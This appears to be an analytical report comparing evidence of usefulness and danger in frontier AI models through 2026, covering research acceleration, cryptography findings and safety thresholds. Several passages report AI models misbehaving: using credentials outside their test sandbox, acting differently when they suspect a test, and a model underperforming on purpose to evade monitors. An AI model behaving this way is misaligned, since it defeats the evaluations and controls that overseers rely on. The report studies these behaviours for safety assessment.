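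The possible effect is large. Help Net Security reports, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Its rate when it suspects nothing is then

observed rate / (1 − share of tests it suspects)

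If it suspects 43% of the tests, the rate is 5.4%, still far better than Mythos 5's. If it suspects 96%, the rate is 78%. This is only an illustration, because the percentages come from different tests, and considering that a situation might be a test is not the same as being convinced. But it shows that a very good score can mean little if a model nearly always suspects a test and behaves differently when it does.

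A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse. In AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 often justified an attack by reasoning that its targets were simulated, so it might have been more careful with people it believed were real. The people in the original incident were real, though, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, because the model had poor reasons for believing it was in a simulation.

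### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

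Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

The discovery is both a danger finding and a research result. The models made it through mathematics, a field in which they had already solved famous problems, so it did not depend on a separate hacking skill that could have lagged behind. It is evidence of ability, and neither company has reported an attack that used it. For now, the remaining risk depends on how long the details stay secret and how quickly organizations replace the affected algorithms.

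Replacing an algorithm across many systems usually takes much longer than fixing a flaw in one program. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses may not stay secret that long, since other laboratories could find them too.

Both companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers test their systems by trying to break them, so strict safeguards could block some of the research that makes cryptography safer. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

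## AI research acceleration as both benefit and danger in 2026

Models that speed up AI research are useful, but the largest developers also treat the speedup as a danger because new threats could arrive faster than people can contain them. Anthropic warns that by the time that happens, AI systems might also do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence.

Faster progress also leaves less time for a plan that depends on models being useful before they become dangerous. Suppose models would have taken two years to go from helping greatly with research to being able to cause a catastrophe. If progress doubles in speed, they take one year, and safety researchers can get the same amount done in that time only if their own work also doubles in speed.

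In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them several times as productive, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own progress. The first finding is about individual productivity, and the other two are about a whole company's progress. *AI research acceleration* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up progress in AI capabilities. It is usually much smaller than the speedup in one researcher's work or in coding alone.

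### How Anthropic defines doubled progress

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives two ways for its models to reach the threshold for automated AI research. Models reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, and twice as fast as in the best stretch of at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research.
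- The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, and not to hiring or more computing power.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. At double the rate, a year's progress would be equivalent to about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

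In this example, researchers would have to triple algorithmic progress to double overall progress, because they work only on the algorithms. If computing power still triples in a year, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3).

### Eight times as much code

In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold. A month earlier, the median estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had been twofold. METR (2026), which has run a similar survey, considers such answers useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

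In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its overall acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, and that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgment. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In the same report, Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

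Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what this could mean for research. The note gives his own view, and others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas production function, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of

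M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the result is √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa converts the effect on researchers into the effect on research as a whole using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labor and computing power each contribute about half. If computing power stays the same, the speed of research is proportional to labor to the power of 0.55. The table applies both steps to Kwa's figures for each quarter.

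| Period | Code per contributor | Researcher's output | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

So research may speed up less than twofold even when eight times as much code is written. The first-quarter figures are reasonably consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that the speedup was well short of a doubling.

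The result depends heavily on the share of time researchers spend coding, which Kwa is very uncertain about. Producing eight times as much code would multiply their output by 1.9 if coding took up 30% of their time, and by 4.3 if it took up 70%.

Kwa's estimate of the increase in output depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code means they code at least 20 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If it can, they now spend nearly all their time coding and are only about five times as fast at it. Across a wide range of assumptions between these cases, the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times.

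Measuring output by the amount of code is a bigger problem. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI wrote code that was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and researchers' output has about doubled. Kwa doesn't think wordiness explains most of the growth, because AI already wrote most of the code when the increase was 2.5-fold, and that figure has more than tripled since. But if people no longer have time to read the code, it could have become more bloated.

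Some of the extra code may be worth little. Kwa has seen people at METR use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for visualizing a project's dependencies. Researchers may also write more code than they need because coding has become more fun. After allowing for these problems and for AI being less helpful with the most important code, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone raised researchers' output about 2.5 times.

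### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The data covered unreleased models, but the team neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

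Anthropic planned to check how it divided its computing power between capability and safety research, but dropped the check partway through. This is unfortunate because the check could have helped show whether safety research is keeping up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable if faster AI research is dangerous, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the main conclusion. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

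Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
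| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and most of these fit the data about equally well. The published figures are therefore much better evidence for some acceleration than for a factor of two.

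METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look too large. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

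The models still mostly assisted people. METR reported that they could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Almost nobody credits coding agents for that, because they were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, which may be because Anthropic started training its models to reason on a large scale later than OpenAI did. The best models overall are not improving about four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if AI assistance had sped up the industry a second time.

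This fits the dates, the lower estimate that METR got when it included other developers, and METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. METR's attribution to AI by October 2026 rests partly on redacted evidence, so outsiders can't tell how well it answers the objection.

A year of scores is too short to separate the two explanations, but more data would help. A late switch to a better training method should speed up progress once, to a new constant rate. If models are speeding up the work on their successors, progress should keep accelerating, unless new ideas become harder to find quickly enough to offset the effect.

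Mythos Preview may also have been a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a jump at Mythos and no other change, but that newer internal models make this view hard to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line, and found a good fit when the new slope was 1.63 times the old one.

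The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR is likewise uncertain how its benchmark results relate to broader abilities.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, puts the figure at about ten. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

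1. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the acceleration may be smaller or partly due to something else.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
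3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the pace takes more labor than reaching it did, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Cotra uses "tenfold speedup" to mean that each researcher seems to have ten days for every calendar day. This is better than having ten times as many researchers, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

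The share of progress that comes from algorithms determines the first step. If that share is a, and overall progress runs at r times the old rate, algorithmic progress has to run at

1 + (r − 1)/a

times its old rate. With r = 2, this is 3 if algorithms provide half of progress, as in Anthropic's example. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that their share is more like 60% to 80%, which gives 2.3 to 2.7.

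The size of the acceleration matters even more, because the second step squares any error in it. The table is based on three of METR's figures, with 80% of the increase in each attributed to AI and equal weight for labor and computing power.

| Measured acceleration | Labor speedup if algorithms provide half of progress | If they provide 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.9 times | 6.0 times | 3.6 times |
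| 2.8 times | 15 times | 7.8 times |

So before the third step, the published evidence is compatible with anything from a twofold to a fifteenfold speedup of researchers.

The assumption of equal weights matters less within the usual range. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labor, 6.0 falls to about 5, and with a weight of 0.4 it rises to about 9. A more serious problem is that, in the model, extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If researchers can't get much further without more computing power for experiments, even a hundredfold labor speedup might not double progress, and the acceleration would need another explanation.

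The third step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find, and the faster that happens, the larger the adjustment. Suppose that each extra year's worth of progress makes the next improvement take 30% more research effort (an invented figure), and that Anthropic has gained one such year. If computing power can't cover the increase, labor would have to rise by a further factor of 1.3², or about 1.7, which would turn a sixfold speedup into a tenfold one.

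Cotra calls the result very uncertain but finds that it agrees surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. The staff answered informal Slack polls by clicking emoji, and METR treated their answers as very loose evidence. The agreement doesn't confirm much, since the calculation could also have produced a figure of 3 or 15.

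Smaller estimates of acceleration come from similar reasoning. *My picture of the present in AI* starts from engineers working 1.6 times as fast and concludes that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Working backward through Cotra's first two steps from a 1.6-fold speedup of all labor gives about the same answer. The estimates therefore differ more because of disagreement over how much faster researchers now work than because of the method used.

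Cotra and Kwa also disagree about how much more labor it takes to double progress. Kwa guesses that Anthropic would reach its threshold when researchers' output had increased about 3.5-fold, which by Greenblatt's formula is enough to double the speed of algorithmic research. But Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capability progress, which also depends on training compute. If algorithms provide half of that progress, doubling it requires a 7.4-fold increase in labor by the same formula.

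The same reasoning suggests a possible runaway process in which better models speed up research and produce still better models. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's third step is a reason for caution about the extrapolation, since models have to keep adding to researchers' speed just to maintain the faster pace.

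### When did Anthropic reach its threshold?

In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

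METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so nobody could have established whether Anthropic had crossed it.

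In early November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

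Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. The policy also uses the words "observe or expect", so a forecast is enough. OpenAI made a similar decision in 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as High for biological weapons mainly to prepare for later models. But Cotra thought METR's findings already put Anthropic over the threshold.

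Acting on a forecast is sensible for this danger, since a company that waits for a doubling to show up clearly in its results may lose much of its time to prepare. But because Anthropic acted on a forecast, its announcement adds less evidence about current models than METR's assessment does.

Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious projects to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, but they do not include a pause.

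### Google DeepMind's contrary evidence

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

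The finding shows that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly accelerating its progress. AI may still have made a difference, because progress might have slowed without it if ideas are getting harder to find. The two companies may also differ in how good their coding models are, how their researchers use them and how their indexes work. Nobody has published an outside assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic.

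Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded more confident in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The company may have changed its mind or improved its tools since October. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and AI could be a major factor in progress without having accelerated it much.

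Data on the use of models inside AI companies also give reason for caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

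Part of the difference may come from whose working time is used to measure the length of a task. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code, so if the companies use their own experts' times, their horizons would look much shorter than METR's for the same model. Adjusting for even a factor of 18 would leave a roughly twofold difference, which could come from the messiness of real work.

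### Where public models still fall short

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, is an update on public models. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had added tasks that take people much longer than its old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

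In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These two tasks resemble the difficult parts of alignment research, such as designing evaluations, more than most coding tasks do. Anthropic's acceleration was in well-specified tasks, so models could be speeding up capability research considerably while remaining poor at deciding what safety researchers should measure. But METR's update covers only public models, and Anthropic's staff were already using stronger ones.

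## Comparing the two records across model generations

Developers usually publish evidence of usefulness separately from evidence of danger, and few people have compared the two. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its development and release of models so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". But as the benefit, it mainly counted keeping the company in a position to do valuable things, not the help its models give researchers. Cotra compared METR's estimate of doubled progress with Anthropic's danger threshold, but only for AI research at one company.

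The table puts the strongest published evidence of each kind side by side. It leaves out disappointing results, such as the 19% slowdown among programmers in METR's 2025 trial.

| Generation | Strongest evidence of usefulness | Strongest danger finding | Safeguards | Not measured or not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (2023–2024) | Agents scored four times as high as experts on two-hour machine-learning tasks, but fell behind with more time | o1-preview helped trained experts plan attacks more than Google did; OpenAI rated the risk Medium | Refusals; ASL-2 at Anthropic | How much models raised scientists' output |
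| Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5 improved a cloning protocol 79-fold | People planning an attack with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet; developers could not rule out serious weapons help | ASL-3 at Anthropic; High safeguards at OpenAI | What scientists could have done for the protocol without GPT-5 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (early 2026) | Agents closed 97% of the gap on an alignment problem where researchers closed 23% | OpenAI could not rule out High hacking ability; Anthropic put Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" for replacing junior researchers | ASL-3 and High safeguards; a report on sabotage risk | Productivity in a reliable controlled trial |
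| Mythos and Fable 5 (mid-2026) | Fable 5 helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture | Mythos Preview exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help | Access for selected organizations only, then a public version that passes some requests to a weaker model | How long experts would take over the same work without a model |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude 5.2 and internal models (late 2026) | Internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | Astra reached the Critical level for hacking; unreleased models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Stricter isolation and monitoring; limited access to the strongest hacking abilities | Danger ratings for the models behind the proofs |

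By August 2026, safeguards were slowing development itself. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. This was a brief, partial version of the pause that some safety plans call for. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to its new, more secure systems.

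### Dates in four fields

| Field | Usefulness first shown | Danger first not ruled out | Danger treated as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Late 2025: GPT-5's cloning protocol | May 2025: Opus 4 | June 2026: Mythos 5, for known weapons |
| Hacking | April 2026: Mythos Preview finds flaws for defenders | February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex (High); August 2026: Astra (Critical) | April 2026: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview; September 2026: Astra (Critical) |
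| Mathematics | May 2026: unit distance conjecture | No threshold | December 2026: weaknesses in cryptography |
| AI research | February 2026: Anthropic's staff report doubled output | February 2026: Opus 4.6 | November 2026: Anthropic announces that it has met its threshold |

The usefulness dates are the most debatable. In February 2025, Google's co-scientist had already suggested drugs that inhibited leukemia cells, and models before Mythos Preview were good at finding software flaws. The February 2026 entry for AI research depends on people's guesses about their own productivity. Anthropic concluded at the time that Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold, though the company was becoming less confident that it could tell.

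Developers confirmed tentative findings of danger much faster in hacking than in biology. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and concluded 25 days later, on September 1, that the model had it. The corresponding step for known biological weapons took Anthropic 13 months and several new models.

One reason is that testers can run an attack on a copy of a system and see whether it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a test and used them in its attacks. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so evaluators depend on written plans, harmless stand-ins and expert opinion.

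The danger in mathematics appeared where none of the three largest developers had set a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses in cryptography about seven months after a model disproved the unit distance conjecture. A policy that tested only for hacking skill might have missed the mathematical ability used to find them.

### Precaution before proof in biology

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 in May 2025, no controlled trial had clearly found that a model helped anyone in a laboratory. Anthropic's small pilot study had found no benefit, and Active Site's trial, which began the next month, found none on its main measure.

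A model can be recorded as dangerous before it is recorded as useful because a finding of danger can require less proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company released Opus 4, states that if Anthropic cannot make the case that a model falls short of a threshold, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A finding that a model speeds up research, by contrast, requires evidence that it does.

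Suppose a trial estimates an uplift of u, with a 95% confidence interval from u/k to u × k. A larger k means a less precise estimate. The trial shows that the model helps if the whole interval is above 1, which requires u to be greater than k. It rules out danger only if the whole interval is below an agreed limit. With the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic used for Opus 4, the trial can't rule out danger if u is greater than 2.8/k.

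| k | Danger not ruled out if the uplift is above | Help shown if the uplift is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Precise trials detect an improving model's help well before the limit becomes a concern, but with imprecise trials the concern tends to come first. The order changes when k is the square root of 2.8, or about 1.67. Anthropic's planning trial had a k of about 1.75 and Active Site's main estimate had one of about 1.9, so both were above that point. Reducing k from 1.9 to 1.3 would take about six times as many participants, or more than 900 people in a trial like Active Site's.

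In this calculation, a model is useful if it helps at all. If usefulness means a large increase in research, the evidence for it would come even later.

The standards favor usefulness in a different way when the evidence is a single achievement. One proof is enough to show that a model can do original mathematics, even if many other attempts failed. The record can therefore overstate how reliably models make discoveries, and it can also understate how much they help an ordinary scientist.

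### Thresholds that changed

Several dates also depend on definitions that developers rewrote as their models improved. Anthropic's threshold for AI research changed the most.

| In force from | What counted as reaching it |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher level: dramatically speeding up the growth in the effective scale of AI |
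| February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, with a clarification that it meant overall capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of the company's researchers, or a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the lower level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer included that level. Readers could have taken the new wording to set the threshold at a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic might have crossed that threshold by March, when its staff's median estimate was a fourfold increase in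 output.

The July clarification matters for companies whose progress looks steady. Google DeepMind's capability index rose at a constant rate, which would not count under Anthropic's definition even if progress would have slowed without AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes mostly made the threshold harder to reach, although a forecast is now enough to meet it.

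The new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to reach because the model must substitute for scarce experts, but easier because damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is now enough. The February version required far more damage. The new wording took effect on May 26, two weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5, which had arguably crossed the February threshold.

thezvi accepts that developers sometimes need to relax their rules, but thinks the bar should be much higher when a model is about to trigger one.

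Anthropic's 2025 policy listed hacking as an ability to investigate and left the threshold for a future version. Anthropic still had no threshold for hacking in July 2026.

OpenAI stopped distinguishing between Low and Medium risk in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The strongest danger finding of 2024, o1-preview's move from Low to Medium, would not show up under the new system because both ratings are below High. OpenAI also moved persuasion, the only category in which it had rated GPT-4o above Low, out of the framework. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework again because models were reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

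Google's changes to its safety framework produce more danger findings at an earlier stage. The first version, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The next version, in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides that its aims differ from its developers'. In April 2026, the company added "tracked" levels, which call for an assessment before a model reaches a critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). As a result, a model can now trigger a danger finding that it would not have triggered a year earlier.

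### Lost tests and hidden models

Test results are harder to compare across generations when evaluators change the tests. OpenAI has retired two of the hacking tests behind its February 2026 High finding because newer models had saturated them. On ExploitBench, one of the replacements, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training, since in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and recalled a different one. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

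Biology has the same problem. Thirteen months after introducing TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI was already considering whether to retire it.

Future tests may also be less able to rule out capabilities, because models are getting better at hiding what they can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, but this result weakens any later argument that a model is safe because it scored low on a capability test.

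The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment bears on both usefulness and danger, so the redactions affect both records.

Companies also keep their strongest models internal. Anthropic's August risk report describes one, Model 2, that the company did not plan to release. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi. On Anthropic's general capability index, it was only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5. A public model can therefore reflect an internal model's general ability fairly well without showing how useful the internal model is for AI research.

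Some of these distortions make the gap look narrower, such as demanding proof of safety or relying on saturated tests, which leave developers unable to rule danger out. Others make it look wider, such as comparing an internal model's proofs with a public model's danger rating or raising a threshold just before a model reaches it.

### Did the gap narrow or widen?

If the gap narrowed, danger findings should have become more serious as models became more useful, and should concern the same models. The generation table fits this prediction well. Developers went from reporting modest help for experts in 2024 to being unable to rule out danger in 2025, and then to withholding one model and rating another Critical in 2026. The models best at finding flaws for defenders were also the best at exploiting them.

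The 2025 findings are weak evidence that the gap between the two records narrowed, because small trials and saturated tests could have produced them even if the models had hardly become more dangerous. The hacking results are much stronger evidence. In 2024, GPT-4o solved none of the college-level problems in OpenAI's hacking competition tests, and two years later Astra was breaking into well-protected software using flaws it had found itself. In AI research, the gap was nearly guaranteed to narrow, because the same doubling of progress counts as both a benefit and a danger.

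Biology fits the pattern less well. OpenAI gave Astra four tests related to the Critical level for biology, all of which involved predicting the results of laboratory experiments, and it missed the indicative threshold on every one. On the one test OpenAI had kept from earlier models, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol had scored 0.529, both below the threshold of 0.600. On a test of predicting protein function, Astra scored 0.40, up from Sol's 0.30 but below the threshold of 0.60.

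OpenAI describes its thresholds for the three new tests as preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 experts, so it is uncertain how close the models are to Critical. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both were given the same tests. Hacking ability improved greatly from one model to the next, but results on some of the biology tests improved little or not at all.

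People who think the gap widened can point out that models' achievements grew much faster than any demonstrated ability to cause a catastrophe. In 16 months, models went from gold medals in a high-school contest to the Riemann hypothesis. Over roughly the same period, graders kept finding critical failures in the plans and protocols that biologists wrote with models.

But this compares mathematics with biology, and internal models with weaker ones that outsiders or volunteers could use. Also, nobody would complete a demonstration of catastrophic ability, so we should expect to see none whether or not the gap widened. Within biology, Anthropic's judgments moved the other way, and it was much less sure that Mythos 5 fell short on novel weapons than it had been about Mythos Preview.

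The gap may also be impossible to measure, because usefulness and danger have no common scale. For example, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, METR's estimated time horizon rose about twelvefold, from one hour to 12. In Anthropic's trials, the average number of critical failures in a virus protocol fell 31%, from 9.6 to 6.6 out of 18. On those figures, usefulness grew much faster than danger.

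A protocol with even one critical failure probably won't work, though, so the chance of having none may matter more than the average. If people passed each of the 18 checks independently and with the same probability, the chance of a flawless protocol would have risen about 240-fold, from about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 3,700. By this measure, danger seems to have grown much faster than usefulness. Real failures aren't independent, so these odds aren't estimates of risk, but the same trials can support opposite conclusions about the gap between them.

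Dates are easier to compare because they use the same scale in both records, but whether danger or usefulness was found first depends on which danger finding is counted. In biology, developers were unable to rule out danger about half a year before GPT-5's protocol provided good evidence of laboratory usefulness, and they treated the danger as present about half a year after it. In hacking, danger was found two months before usefulness based on the failure to rule out High, but five months after it based on OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached Critical.

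A developer that planned to pause as soon as it could not rule out danger would have stopped before it had a model proven useful in the laboratory. If it had waited until it judged the danger to be present, it would have had about six months of useful biology work first, but with models whose danger it could not rule out.
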